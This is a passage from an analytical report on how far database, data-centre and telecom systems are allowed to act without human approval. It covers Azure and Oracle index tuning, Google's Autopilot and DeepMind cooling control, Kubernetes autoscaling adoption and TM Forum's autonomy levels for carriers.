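Dropping indexes carries a similar risk. The service treats an index as unused if no query has used it for 90 days, but the gap between two quarterly reports can be 92 days. It could therefore drop an index that speeds up such a report just before the report is due, without validation detecting any harm. If the problem surfaced more than 21 days later, the service's record of the change would be gone unless the customer had stored it elsewhere. The risk is smaller because the service never drops indexes that enforce unique values and, on the more expensive Premium and Business Critical tiers, drops only duplicates.

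Customers can also protect individual tables from unwanted changes. If they discard a recommendation, automatic tuning will never apply it unless they restore it to the list. They can also cancel a change while it is waiting for a quiet period, but this doesn't give them a guaranteed time to veto it, because the wait depends on the load and may end before anyone looks if the database is quiet.

Validation matters even more when advice is unpredictable. In *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, an OpenAI language model since overtaken by newer ones, to recommend indexes for 127 queries, five times each. They compared the results with those of Microsoft's Database Tuning Advisor, a conventional tool. With the best of the model's five recommendations, 31 percent of the queries ran at least 20 percent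 faster than with the tool's. But the model's recommendations for the same query varied greatly, and the worst caused severe slowdowns.

The only way to know which attempt is best is to build the indexes and run the query. Wang and colleagues therefore call validation essential to using language models this way, but warn that building indexes and running the workload can be expensive and disruptive. They suggest testing on a temporary branch of the database instead.

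### Oracle tests before users see the index

Oracle's automatic indexing, available since version 19c of its database, has three modes. In "implement" mode it creates indexes and lets queries use them. In "report only" mode it creates them but keeps them invisible, so users' queries are unaffected. In "off" mode it creates no new indexes, but existing automatic indexes stay in use.

Chakkappen and colleagues describe a background task that runs about every 15 minutes. It first records each candidate index as a description only, which takes up no space. It then checks whether the optimiser would use the index for the most demanding recent queries. If so, it builds the index, still invisible to users, and runs those queries to measure the difference, counting the extra work the index adds to writes. The task makes an index visible only if it improves a query by more than a set threshold.

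Azure's service tests an index on live traffic, so a bad index affects users until the service reverts it. Oracle's method catches many bad indexes earlier, but its test queries use some of the production system's capacity. Oracle limits the resources these queries can use and skips tables with very heavy changes or bulk loads, a rule that might have prevented the slow loads in Virtual-DBA's case.

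The two systems also respond differently when an index helps most queries and harms one. According to Wu and colleagues, Microsoft reverts all the recommended indexes, an approach they call naive. Oracle keeps the index and makes the harmed query use its earlier plan, so the other queries keep their gains. Chakkappen and colleagues measured a 15 percent improvement in performance on a customer's workload, though this is Oracle's test of its own product.

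Meta has a similar index manager. Yadav, Valluri and Zaït (2026) report in *AIM* that it works on thousands of production databases, with what they call a "no regression" guarantee. Ding and colleagues found that customers wanted such a guarantee before they would accept full automation.

IBM's DB2 has an advisor that only recommends indexes, but the database can adjust its own memory allocation. Memory settings are a natural place to start automating because the software can usually reverse a change within moments, whereas a large index may take hours to rebuild.

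### A scale for self-driving databases

Pavlo, Butrovich and colleagues propose six levels of autonomy for databases in *Make Your Database System Dream of Electric Sheep* (2021). They borrowed the comparison with self-driving cars.

| Level | What the database does | What people do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | Only what people tell it | Everything else | None |
| 1. Assistant | Recommends improvements | Select them, choose when to apply them and monitor the results | Index and settings advisors |
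| 2. Mixed | Makes some changes alongside people | Make others, which may conflict with the software's | A 2008 prototype for DB2 |
| 3. Local | Each component adapts by itself, without coordination or long-term planning | Turn each component's autonomy on or off | Azure's automatic indexing; memory allocation in Oracle and DB2 |
| 4. Directed | Manages all its components and recognises when to ask for help | Give general direction, such as warning of a surge in traffic | None |
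| 5. Self-driving | Coordinates everything, plans for future demand and explains its actions | Choose the objective and the limits, such as a budget | None; their research system NoisePage aims for it |

Levels 1 and 3 differ in who decides, as on Sheridan's scale. Above level 3, the scale mainly measures how well the parts of the database work together. An index component that acts without approval but can't coordinate with the component that manages memory stays at level 3, however reliable it becomes. The scale therefore meets IBM's 2001 requirement that autonomic computing involve self-management of the whole system, but it is less useful to an administrator deciding whether to turn on one automatic function.

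Azure's Apply button also fits the scale poorly. A person selects the recommendation, as at level 1, but the service decides when to apply it and monitors the result, tasks that people do at level 1.

NoisePage shows what the higher levels would require. It forecasts which queries will arrive over the next hour, day or week, and predicts the benefit of each possible change and the resources it would use. It then searches for a good sequence of changes, applies them and repeats. A forecast would let it build an index before a busy period instead of during one. Pavlo and colleagues also recommend making one change at a time, recording each one and specifying how to undo it, so the software can learn which change had which effect. In 2021 they thought full autonomy was still years away.

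### The closure of OtterTune

Pavlo also co-founded OtterTune, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Its software continually adjusted the settings of PostgreSQL and MySQL databases, according to Datamation's *Database-Tuning Platform OtterTune Launches*. OtterTune announced $12 million in new funding in 2022. Two years later it had closed, and Postgres.FM's *Postgres startup ecosystem* listed it among several database startups that had shut down.

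The closure shows that this company didn't build a lasting business from automatic tuning, but it is weak evidence about whether the technology worked, because startups with good products can also run out of money or lose a buyer. In *Does machine learning for database optimization work in the real world?*, co-founder Bohan Zhang mentions having tuned customers' databases with both machine learning and expert knowledge, which suggests the software did not entirely replace experts.

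OtterTune, as an independent company, also had a harder job than Microsoft, which already runs its customers' databases, can learn from millions of them and offers tuning as part of the service. An outside firm has to persuade each customer to pay separately and to let its software change a production system. OtterTune could have failed to persuade customers even if its tuning was as good as Microsoft's.

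### The level of each action

Pavlo and colleagues put Azure's automatic indexing at level 3, which is right for databases with the option turned on. By default, though, Azure only recommends index changes. The table places each action on Sheridan's scale.

| Action in Azure SQL Database | Default | Sheridan level by default | Sheridan level when automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going back to an earlier plan | Automatic | 8 | 8 |
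| Creating an index | Recommendation | 4 with the script, 5 with the Apply button | 8 |
| Dropping an index | Recommendation | 4 with the script, 5 with the Apply button | 8 |

The automatic actions are at level 8 because customers can look them up in the tuning history. For customers who set up email notifications, the actions are closer to level 7, where the software always reports what it did.

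On IBM's scale, index tuning is at the predictive level by default and at the adaptive level once a customer turns on the automatic option. The software has been capable of the adaptive level since 2016, but a decade later customers of Microsoft's main database service still have to turn it on for indexes.

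## Resource limits and cooling at Google

Google has moved two systems in its own data centres from giving advice to taking action. One, called Autopilot, sets how much processor time and memory each program may use. The other, built with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, controls the servers' cooling equipment. Because Google was automating its own machines, it did not have to leave the decision to customers, as Microsoft did with indexes, but it still had to persuade the engineers whose programs ran on those machines.

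### Why people ask for too much

Google's engineers submit their programs to Borg, a system that places work on clusters of machines, typically about 10,000 to a cluster. A program, or job, usually runs as many identical tasks on different machines. Each job has limits on the processor time and memory that each of its tasks may normally use. Borg slows down a task that exceeds its processor limit on a busy machine. It immediately kills a task that exceeds a "hard" memory limit (an out-of-memory error), but kills one that exceeds a "soft" limit only if the machine is running short of memory.

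In *Autopilot* (2020), Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues explain why engineers set these limits too high. Traffic changes by the hour and by the week, and each new version of a program has different needs, so load test results soon go out of date. Engineers would rather waste money on a high limit than risk an outage with a low one. Google charges teams for what they reserve and caps the total, but this had little effect. Among long-running jobs with manual limits, average slack, the share of reserved memory that a job doesn't use, was 46 percent for soft limits and 60 percent for hard ones.

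Borg recovers some of this waste by allocating more resources than the machines have. Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020), in *Borg*, studied eight clusters in May 2019 and found that the jobs' limits added up to well over the total capacity. This relied on jobs not using all they had requested, which was a reasonable assumption, since the high-priority jobs used only about 30 percent of the processor time and 65 percent of the memory allocated to them.

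### How Autopilot calculates a limit

The simpler of Autopilot's two methods uses a moving window of past usage. For memory, it starts from the highest use in each five-minute period. For most large jobs it then works as follows:

1. It multiplies each reading by a weight, w = 2^(−a/48), where a is the reading's age in hours. A reading therefore loses half its weight every two days.
2. It multiplies the result by the size of the reading, so high usage counts for more.
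3. It finds the level that covers 98 percent of the weighted total.
4. It adds a safety margin of 10 to 15 percent (less for large limits), then uses the highest recommendation of the past hour.

Suppose a new job produces 100 readings every two days. In the first two days, 90 readings are 4 GB and 10 are 8 GB. All later readings are 4 GB. The table treats readings from the same two-day period as equally old and adds a 10 percent margin.

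| Time since the busy period | Weighted total at 4 GB | Weighted total at 8 GB | Share at 8 GB | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 80 | 18% | 8.8 GB |
| 2 days | 580 | 40 | 6.5% | 8.8 GB |
| 4 days | 690 | 20 | 2.8% | 8.8 GB |
| 6 days | 745 | 10 | 1.3% | 4.4 GB |

The limit stays high until the 8 GB readings make up less than 2 percent of the total. Without step 2, it would have fallen after four days, when those readings were only 1.4 percent of the weighted count. Autopilot sets limits more cautiously for small jobs, which are less able to tolerate losing a task, and by default bases them on the recent peak. It uses the average for the processor time of batch jobs, which have no strict deadline, because a short slowdown does little harm.

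The second method uses machine learning. It runs many simple models, and each model calculates a penalty for every possible limit: penalty = w₁ × (readings above the limit) + w₂ × (readings below it) + w₃ if the limit has to change. Suppose 97 recent readings are at 4 GB and three are at 8 GB, and ignore w₃. If w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 1, the penalty is 30 for a 4 GB limit and 97 for an 8 GB limit, so the model picks 4 GB. If w₁ is 50, the penalty for 4 GB rises to 150 and the model picks 8 GB. The models differ in how fast they discount old readings and how much margin they add, and Autopilot uses whichever would have done best on that job's history.

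Google's engineers choose the weights, which roughly reflect the cost of lost business relative to the cost of machines. They kept the models simple partly so they could explain a limit to the job's owner.

Autopilot can calculate how almost any other limit would have performed without trying it, by checking which recorded usage readings would have exceeded that limit. The exception is when a limit was so low that Borg killed the task. An index tuner cannot evaluate untried indexes this way.

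### How Borg applies the limit

Autopilot passes the chosen limit to Borg, which checks whether the job's tasks still fit on their machines. If a task needs more room, Borg may evict lower-priority tasks, and it usually takes a few tens of seconds to find a new place for an evicted task. No one approves the change, but owners can look it up on a dashboard, which puts Autopilot at level 8 on Sheridan's scale. Owners can also set upper and lower bounds on the limit in advance.

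These evictions do little harm because Google's services already had to tolerate evictions. Borg regularly evicts tasks to install security updates or make room for more important work, and it publishes the highest eviction rate that owners should expect. Services run spare tasks to cope with evictions up to that rate, so Autopilot can make an occasional mistake as long as actual evictions stay below it.

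### Savings and failures

Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs over a month. A job-day is one job running for one day. In the last row, a job-day counts as seriously affected if the number of out-of-memory errors exceeded both four and a seventh of the job's task count.

| Measure | Manual, hard limit | Manual, soft limit | Autopilot, moving window | Autopilot, machine learning |
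|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slack | 60% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Job-days with no out-of-memory errors | 98.7% | 97.5% | over 99.5% | over 99.5% |
| Errors per task per day | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Job-days seriously affected | 862 | 1,059 | 142 | 109 |

The machine learning method caused more errors in total than the moving window but fewer bad days. Rzadca and colleagues designed it to risk an occasional error in jobs that can tolerate one, in return for larger savings. Their claim of a tenfold cut in severely affected jobs is about right, since the last row shows an eightfold cut against hard limits and a nearly tenfold cut against soft ones.

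Google didn't assign jobs to these groups at random, so the jobs on Autopilot may have been easier to manage. A before-and-after comparison of 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month partly addresses this problem. Their average slack fell from 75 to 20 percent, and the memory they wasted fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. Job-days with at least one out-of-memory error fell from 348 to 48. The sample includes only jobs that switched successfully, although Rzadca and colleagues report that most did. Autopilot also changed hard limits to soft ones, which may explain some of the drop in errors.

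Autopilot also changes limits more often than people would have time to. In a month, the owners of 10,000 jobs with manual limits changed them only 334 times. At half an hour per change, that took about 167 hours. Autopilot changes limits a few hundred times as often. Making 300 times as many changes by hand would take about 50,000 hours a month, or roughly 300 full-time staff. Requiring approval for each change would therefore have removed most of the benefit.

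Automatic limits can make faults harder to diagnose. One team blamed Autopilot when its job kept running out of memory, and took weeks to find the bug in its own program. They can also help when a program has a memory leak, which makes it use more and more memory. Rzadca and colleagues describe a leak in a job with a manual limit that began to kill tasks and set off alerts at about 17:30. An engineer didn't manage to raise the limit until 19:30. The researchers argue that Autopilot would probably have raised it in time to prevent the errors, giving the staff longer to find the leak. But without the errors, the staff might not have known there was a leak. Most users in an internal survey preferred hard limits for jobs they managed by hand, and such limits reveal leaks sooner.

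### How Google won over job owners

Google tested each new method of setting limits in stages. Engineers first ran it on past usage records, then in the live system as a dry run, which logged its recommendations but didn't apply them. They looked most closely at the jobs it handled worst. Next they let it set real limits for a small fraction of users in one cluster. If a job failed there, its traffic would move to other clusters. Finally, they introduced it one cluster at a time, several hours apart, and could roll it back if something went wrong.

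Google's standard dashboard showed job owners the limits Autopilot would have set, next to the job's actual usage, even for jobs that didn't use Autopilot. Owners could see how it would have handled a busy Monday or a faulty new version of their program before giving it any control. This is better evidence than a count of accepted recommendations, but it can't show how a program would behave after Borg killed one of its tasks.

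Google then turned Autopilot on by default for all new jobs and for existing small ones, whose limits added up to about ten machines or less. It told users well in advance and let them opt out, and met "practically no user backlash". Large, high-priority jobs still needed their owners' explicit consent. In 2020, other owners still had to turn Autopilot on with a setting, but Google was making it the default for them too.

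Advance notice with an opt-out works like a veto window, except that the owner vetoes a whole class of future actions instead of one. It takes far less of the owner's time than approving each change, but the owner has to decide before any of those changes exist, and an owner who never read the notice counts as having accepted.

Some teams had spent years refining their own formulas. A file storage service, for instance, can predict its needs better from the total size of its files than from past memory use. Google let such teams keep their formulas and have Autopilot apply the results. Within three months these custom formulas managed 13 percent of the resources in Google's fleet.

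By 2020, jobs on Autopilot accounted for over 48 percent of Google's fleet-wide resource use. It is unclear how much of this came from jobs whose owners chose Autopilot. Small jobs, which used Autopilot by default, probably contributed less than their number would suggest, because the largest 1 percent of jobs consumed over 99 percent of resources, according to Tirmazi and colleagues. But new jobs of any size also started with Autopilot on.

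### The same idea outside Google

Kubernetes, the open-source program that restarts failed applications, has a similar tool called the Vertical Pod Autoscaler. A pod is one running copy of an application. Rzadca and colleagues report that Autopilot's moving window directly inspired the Kubernetes tool, but the Kubernetes tool's users have been much slower to let it act.

The official Kubernetes documentation page *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* lists several modes for the autoscaler. In "Off" mode it only records recommendations, which people can apply by hand. In "Initial" mode it sets a pod's resources only when the pod starts. In "Recreate" mode it replaces running pods whose settings differ too much from its recommendations. In newer modes it tries to change a pod's resources while the pod keeps running. Users can also set minimum and maximum resources for each application.

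The best available figure for adoption comes from *10 insights on real-world container use* (2023) by Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Less than 1 percent of its customers with Kubernetes used the tool, a share that hadn't grown since 2021. That share includes customers who used the tool only for advice, so even fewer let it act on its own.

Most organisations that use Kubernetes accept some automatic scaling. By 2025, according to Datadog's *State of Containers and Serverless*, over 64 percent of them used its horizontal autoscaler, which adds and removes whole pods. Yet most workloads used less than half the memory and less than a quarter of the processor time they had requested.

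The difference has practical causes. The horizontal autoscaler comes with Kubernetes, but users have to install the vertical autoscaler separately. In 2023 the vertical autoscaler was still a test version, and Datadog noted that its documentation advised against using both on the same metrics. For years it also had to restart a pod to change its resources. Gardener's *In-Place Resource Updates* reports that Kubernetes has allowed changes without a restart by default since version 1.33. That removes one obstacle, but the 2023 figure predates the change, so it doesn't show whether more people now use the tool.

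Google's paid version is closer to automatic. According to Google Cloud's *Vertical Pod autoscaling*, the feature is on by default in the company's most automated type of cluster, and if a user sets up an autoscaler without choosing a mode, it makes changes itself. But the user still has to set one up for an application, whereas a new job inside Google gets Autopilot unless its owner opts out.

CloudBolt's *The Kubernetes Automation Trust Gap No One Talks About* (2026) is a more recent survey of 321 practitioners at companies with at least 1,000 employees, and it covers automatic changes made with any tool. When a system recommended reducing the processor time or memory of a live application, 27 percent said the system usually applied the change automatically within set limits. CloudBolt reports that 71 percent required human review, though its detailed answers add up to 69 percent. Only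 17 percent had continuous automatic optimisation, while 59 percent let new code go live without manual approval.

CloudBolt sells software for this job, so it benefits from presenting the hesitation as a problem to solve, but its explanation is plausible. Cutting memory removes a safety margin, and the harm may not appear until a rare surge in traffic. Staff responsible for live systems trusted automatic changes less than engineering directors did. When asked what would increase their trust, 48 percent of those who answered named seeing what the software was doing, and 23 percent named rollback.

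CloudBolt also argues that manual review can't keep up, since 100 clusters with 50 pods each could need 5,000 decisions a day. That estimate is probably too high, because identical pods can share one setting and Autopilot made no change on about 70 percent of job-days. But even 500 decisions a day would be too many for most teams, as 69 percent of respondents thought manual adjustment became impractical before 250 changes a day.

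### From advice to control in the cooling plant

Cooling a data centre takes pumps, chillers and cooling towers, which affect one another differently depending on the weather. In 2016, DeepMind announced a system that recommended how to run them. DeepMind's researchers trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently the data centre would use energy. Other networks predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation wouldn't push them outside the safe range. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves.

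Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that those operators had learned some better methods from the system, such as spreading the load over more machines. But following its advice took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand. By August 2018, the software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

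Every five minutes, the new system reads the sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and chooses those that should use the least energy within its safety limits. An operator who had to approve each round would face 288 decisions a day. Google relies instead on eight safety mechanisms, which come into play at different points:

- Before an action, the software estimates its own confidence and discards any option it is unsure about. It then checks the chosen action against limits that the operators have set. The data centre's local control system checks it again against its own limits.
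- While the system runs, it maintains constant communication with the plant, and continuous monitoring looks for any breach of the limits.
- After a breach, control passes automatically to a neutral state. The handover is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment, and conventional rules can run the plant without the AI.
- At any time, an operator can override an action or leave AI control altogether.

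When AI control ends, the older automatic rules take over, so the operator doesn't have to run the pumps by hand. This avoids much of the danger that psychologists found in experiments where people who were out of practice suddenly had to do the whole task. The operator still has to recognise when to intervene, which may be difficult because good actions can also look odd. One operator was amazed that the system had learned to save energy by using winter weather to make colder water than normal, but a faulty decision to do the same might have looked just as clever.

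### What the cooling system saved

DeepMind reported that, in the advisory stage, one live data centre used 40 percent less energy for cooling when it followed the recommendations. Staff turned them on and off to compare. The saving cut the site's overhead, meaning all the energy that didn't go to the computers, by 15 percent. If the computers used 100 units of energy and everything else used 12, a 15 percent cut in overhead would save 1.8 units, or 1.6 percent of the total. Even a saving that small is worth a lot to a company with Google's electricity bill.

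Under direct control, the saving was 12 percent at launch and around 30 percent nine months later, as the system gathered more data. These figures measure the energy needed for each unit of cooling, compared with the period before AI control, so they aren't directly comparable with the 40 percent. Gamble and Gao explain that Google kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety. So there is no evidence that direct control saved more energy than advice did, though it clearly saved the operators work.

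The evidence comes from Google's own announcements. According to Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018), much of the data from the company's studies remained unpublished. Google did publish a separate trial that year, *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, in which Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) found that a learning system could safely regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor after just a few hours. They warned that unexpected events and expensive failures often complicate using such systems on real equipment.

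Less is known about what happened after 2018. Data Centre Magazine (2026) says the DeepMind system was deployed across Google's global fleet from 2016, but DeepMind's own account describes a test at one site. The magazine also gives the 15 percent as an improvement in the whole ratio of total energy to computing energy. In the example above, that would reduce the ratio from 1.12 to 0.95, which is impossible because a building can't use less energy than the computers inside it.

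Google reports an average ratio of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, against an industry average of 1.54, but doesn't say how much of the difference comes from AI control. Uptime Institute (2026), a data-centre research firm, notes that the 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark and warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what other operators would save. Google probably still uses AI to control cooling in some form, but the number of sites and the current saving are uncertain.

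### Why these systems were allowed to act

Whether people let software make a change seems to depend more on the damage it could do before it is reversed than on how easy it is to reverse. Autopilot can replace a bad limit within minutes, and the cooling plant can return to its old rules. Kubernetes users can also reverse a change to a memory setting, yet few have let software make one. Google's services were built to lose a task without failing, while a company that runs a single copy of an application may have an outage every time that copy restarts.

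Autopilot can easily compare resource limits using past records, so a dry run gave owners good evidence at almost no risk. The cooling system has to rely on predictions because it can't measure what other pump settings would have done. Google still gave the system control, but within a narrow range and with several checks.

It also helped that Google owned the whole system, so it received the savings, paid for the failures and could change Borg to suit Autopilot. Some conflict remained, because the engineer who gets called at night about a failed job isn't the person who buys the servers, but ownership gave Google the authority to change the default for everyone.

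The changed default best explains how Autopilot spread to small and new jobs, though Google made the change only after long testing. In the cooling plant, the operators were already tired of carrying out the software's advice. Kubernetes developers could try Google's approach by turning on the vertical autoscaler for small applications, with notice and an opt-out. More people would almost certainly use it, but the developers couldn't know which applications would survive a restart, as Google did for its own services.

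## Telecom networks and their levels 0 to 5

Carriers, the companies that run phone and broadband networks, publicly announce their autonomy levels. They use a six-level scale from TM Forum, an association of more than 800 telecom and technology companies. Several surveys now count the carriers at each level, which IBM's progress reports never did for customers on its five-level scale. The counts need careful reading because carriers mostly grade themselves, and the level they announce may apply to anything from one function to a whole network.

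### Who does what at each level

The scale grew out of a project that TM Forum began with the white paper *Autonomous Networks* (2019). TM Forum's guide *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides the running of a network into five activities. Awareness means collecting data and noticing a problem, analysis means finding the cause, decision means choosing a remedy, and execution means carrying it out. Intent means turning what the business or a customer wants into instructions for the network, and checking whether the network delivered it.

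| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1. Assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2. Partial | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3. Conditional | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4. High | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5. Full | System | System | System | System | System |

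A carrier can claim levels 1 to 4 for selected functions, but level 5 has to cover all of them.

The table combines the stages of a task with a scale of levels. In the four-stage model that Sheridan helped to develop, each stage can have its own level, but TM Forum fixes the order in which people hand over the work to software. Some real arrangements therefore don't match any row. For example, a network where software does all the monitoring and execution but engineers do all the analysis is at level 3 for awareness and level 1 for analysis.

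IBM's scale automated analysis before action, at its predictive level. TM Forum's scale instead gives execution to the system by level 2, while people still make the decisions. A script that enters the same setting in 5,000 base stations is executing an engineer's decision, so fully automated execution doesn't mean that the software acts on its own judgement. The software moves from advising to acting on its own decisions between levels 2 and 4, as the decision column shows.

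Level 3 is the hardest to interpret, because people and software share the decision. They could do so in at least three ways:

- The software proposes a remedy and an engineer approves it.
- The software acts unless an engineer objects within a time limit.
- The software decides about familiar faults and leaves the rest to engineers.

A carrier using any of these could report level 3, although they give engineers very different jobs. *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, from 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards, has almost the same table and explicitly leaves the pattern of collaboration open because it depends on the situation.

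### The 3GPP and ITU-T versions

3GPP's levels assign the five activities to people and systems exactly as TM Forum's do. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also defines six levels in its recommendation ITU-T Y.3173. These levels grade a network's "intelligence" rather than its autonomy, and the term for handling intent is "demand mapping", but they follow much the same pattern.

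The most important difference between TM Forum and 3GPP is the role of people at level 5. According to 3GPP, a decision that a person has reviewed takes priority over the system's own decision at every level, including level 5. An engineer can therefore overrule even a fully autonomous network, so 3GPP's level 5 is below level 10 on Sheridan's scale. TM Forum describes level 5 as machines generating their own goals with no people involved, and expects that some carriers may never want it.

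3GPP also specifies what a level applies to. Its letter to TM Forum says a level can apply to a single piece of equipment, one part of the network, several parts together, or a whole communication service. Sheridan's scale does not specify scope. A carrier's announcement of "level 4 for faults in single base stations" would be much easier to understand than "level 4" alone.

### One fault at levels 2, 3 and 4

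Suppose a phone mast stops carrying calls at three in the morning and sets off 40 alarms. A program in its control unit has frozen, and a restart would fix it. 3GPP's framework, together with the task list for faults in 3GPP's *Generic autonomous network level*, gives roughly this division of work:

- Level 2: the software filters the alarms and helps to find the cause, using rules that engineers have written. The engineer on duty decides to restart the unit, and the software carries out the restart.
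- Level 3: the software collects and filters the alarms, recognises the fault and locates it without help. For certain faults it also chooses the remedy, again under rules that people have specified. If those rules cover a frozen control unit, the mast is working again before anyone has looked at it. If not, the engineer has to choose.
- Level 4: the software makes the decision and, in certain situations, also writes the rules. An engineer might set the goal that no mast should be out of service for more than ten minutes. The software works out how to achieve this and checks whether it succeeded.

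People still do some of the work at level 4. Under TM Forum's target for fault repair at this level, staff review high-risk commands before the system runs them and visit sites to replace hardware. A carrier could reach level 4 while its engineers still approved the most dangerous actions one by one. An engineer therefore can't tell from a carrier's level whether a particular command will wait for approval.

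People also have to settle conflicts between goals. One control loop may switch off a transmitter to save energy while another is meant to keep download speeds up. TM Forum warns that a level 4 system may be unable to resolve such a conflict.

China Mobile sought level 4 to reduce the work of repairing faults. TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center* reports that the company handled 30,000 faults a month in 2023 in one part of its network in Guangdong province. Its experts spent an average of 45 minutes on each, or 22,500 hours a month, the work of about 140 full-time staff. With the equipment maker Huawei, the company built an operations centre that TM Forum describes as needing no human oversight of critical functions.

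The reported savings are smaller than that description suggests. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* reports that level 4 cut back-office labour in China Mobile's operations centres by more than 30 percent and repair times by an average of 30 percent. If the labour cut was close to 30 percent, about two-thirds of the back-office work remained. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* compares the scale with the one for self-driving cars and notes that a level 4 network still has an operations team.

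### Self-organising networks

Well before TM Forum created its scale, carriers had to choose between approving network changes themselves and letting software make them. Around 2008, 3GPP began adding self-organising functions to the standards for 4G networks. These functions can, for example, update the list of neighbouring cells a phone may switch to, move traffic away from a crowded cell, or adjust an antenna's coverage.

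3GPP's requirements allowed carriers to run these functions in open loop, with staff confirming each change, or in closed loop. They also called for an easy move to closed loop as carriers came to trust the functions, so 3GPP presumably expected many carriers to prefer confirming changes at first. IBM had expected the same of its customers. It is uncertain how many carriers later made the move, or for which functions.

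A carrier might hesitate to automate antenna adjustments because a change that looks good for one cell can be bad for the wider area. For example, tilting an antenna downwards can strengthen the signal near the mast but leave a gap further away, which a neighbouring antenna then has to cover.

T-Mobile's US network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a January 2026 winter storm that cut power to more than a million customers, the company's technology chief told a conference covered in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. Engineers would have needed 500 hours to spend one minute checking each adjustment. The total doesn't measure how many adjustments improved service.

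Verizon, another US carrier, has a clearer rule for closing the loop than engineers' trust alone. Its director Michael Hanson says in IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* that people stay involved in decisions whose results aren't yet predictable. Verizon judges each action separately. Once measurements show that an action "consistently drives the right outcome", the company moves it to closed loop and keeps monitoring it. Hanson doesn't say how many good results are enough.

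### How many carriers are at each level

The most detailed count comes from a 2025 survey in which IBM and TM Forum asked 200 telecom executives in six countries to grade their own companies.

| Level | Share of executives, 2025 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 0% |

The average level is 1.9 (1 × 0.31 + 2 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.22 + 4 × 0.06 ≈ 1.9). Thirty-nine percent of the executives expected to be at level 3 by 2028, and 22 percent expected to be at level 4.

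TM Forum's own survey, published in March 2026, covered 125 people at 80 companies. Fierce Network reports that 21 percent of respondents put their company at level 3 or above overall, up from 19 percent a year earlier. In a sample of 125, two percentage points are two or three people, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

A survey by the consultancy Accenture, also reported by Fierce Network, found 79 percent of carriers at level 0 or 1, about twice the 38 percent in IBM's survey. The chip maker NVIDIA found 88 percent of organisations between levels 1 and 3, according to its *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, but that range is too wide to show how advanced most of them are.

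The numbers are much higher for individual parts of a network. *Accelerating Autonomous Networks*, by the consultancy Bain, reports that 20 percent of surveyed carriers claimed level 4 or 5 in selected areas. The telecom research firm Heavy Reading (2025) surveyed 107 people, 51 of whom worked for companies that had been assessed. Just under half of those 51 reported level 4 or 5 in two areas, the outer part of the data network and fixed wireless broadband. Companies that choose to be assessed are probably ahead of the rest.

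Despite these differences, the surveys agree that few carriers run their whole network at level 4. Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks* puts most carriers at level 1 or 2 across all their operations, while TM Forum puts most between levels 2 and 3. At a typical carrier, people therefore still make many of the decisions, though software may carry them out.

### The target of level 4 by 2025

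In 2023, TM Forum set carriers the goal of reaching level 4 "in key domains in 2025", as its chief executive, Nik Willetts, recalled in Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*. By November 2024, fourteen carriers had announced that they aimed to reach level 4 in some of their operations by 2025, according to Analysys Mason's *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs* (2024). Mobile World Live's *China Mobile and Huawei unveil world's largest commercial 5G-A IntelligentRAN network*, a press release about Huawei equipment, attributed this goal to "most operators around the world".

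Among the carriers in TM Forum's guide, Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Indonesia's Telkomsel aimed for level 4 by 2025, as did Saudi Arabia's stc in some functions. China Telecom wanted to reach it in 40 percent of its most valuable functions as early as 2024. That year, about two dozen carriers tested themselves on fault repair and averaged level 2.8 for the radio network, which connects phones to masts, and 2.5 for the core network, which routes calls and data. TM Forum called these levels "relatively low" given what some of the carriers had promised.

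Several carriers reached level 4 for particular functions in 2025. TM Forum began validating carriers' scores in June and had issued 48 certificates by November, according to TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation*. The highest score, 4.0, went to China Mobile's subsidiaries in Henan and Guangdong for repairing faults in their data networks, and to Thailand's True for saving energy and maintaining service quality. Saudi Arabia's stc scored 3.6 for handling faults in its data network, just below its general goal, although it had named the core network as its priority.

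In November 2025, TM Forum gave 35 of these certificates to 21 "operators", but 12 of those operators were units of three Chinese groups, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Counting each group once leaves 12 companies. IBM's survey didn't include China, which may be one reason its results are less impressive.

Most of the carriers' pledges to meet the target covered only some operations. TM Forum's *DTW Ignite 2025 advances composable, autonomous and AI-driven telco transformation* (2025) declared that the target had become "a reality" for leading carriers across a range of areas, which is fair if reaching it in one function is enough. But the analyst van der Lande (2025), in *Autonomous networks*, found that early attempts had limited success, and it is very unlikely that any large carrier ran its whole network at level 4 by the end of 2025.

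In November 2026, TM Forum awarded more than 35 autonomous network validations at one event (TeleSemana, *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas*, 2026). The same month, the Malaysian carrier DNB gained a level 4 validation for managing faults in its radio network (TeleSemana, *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4*, 2026).

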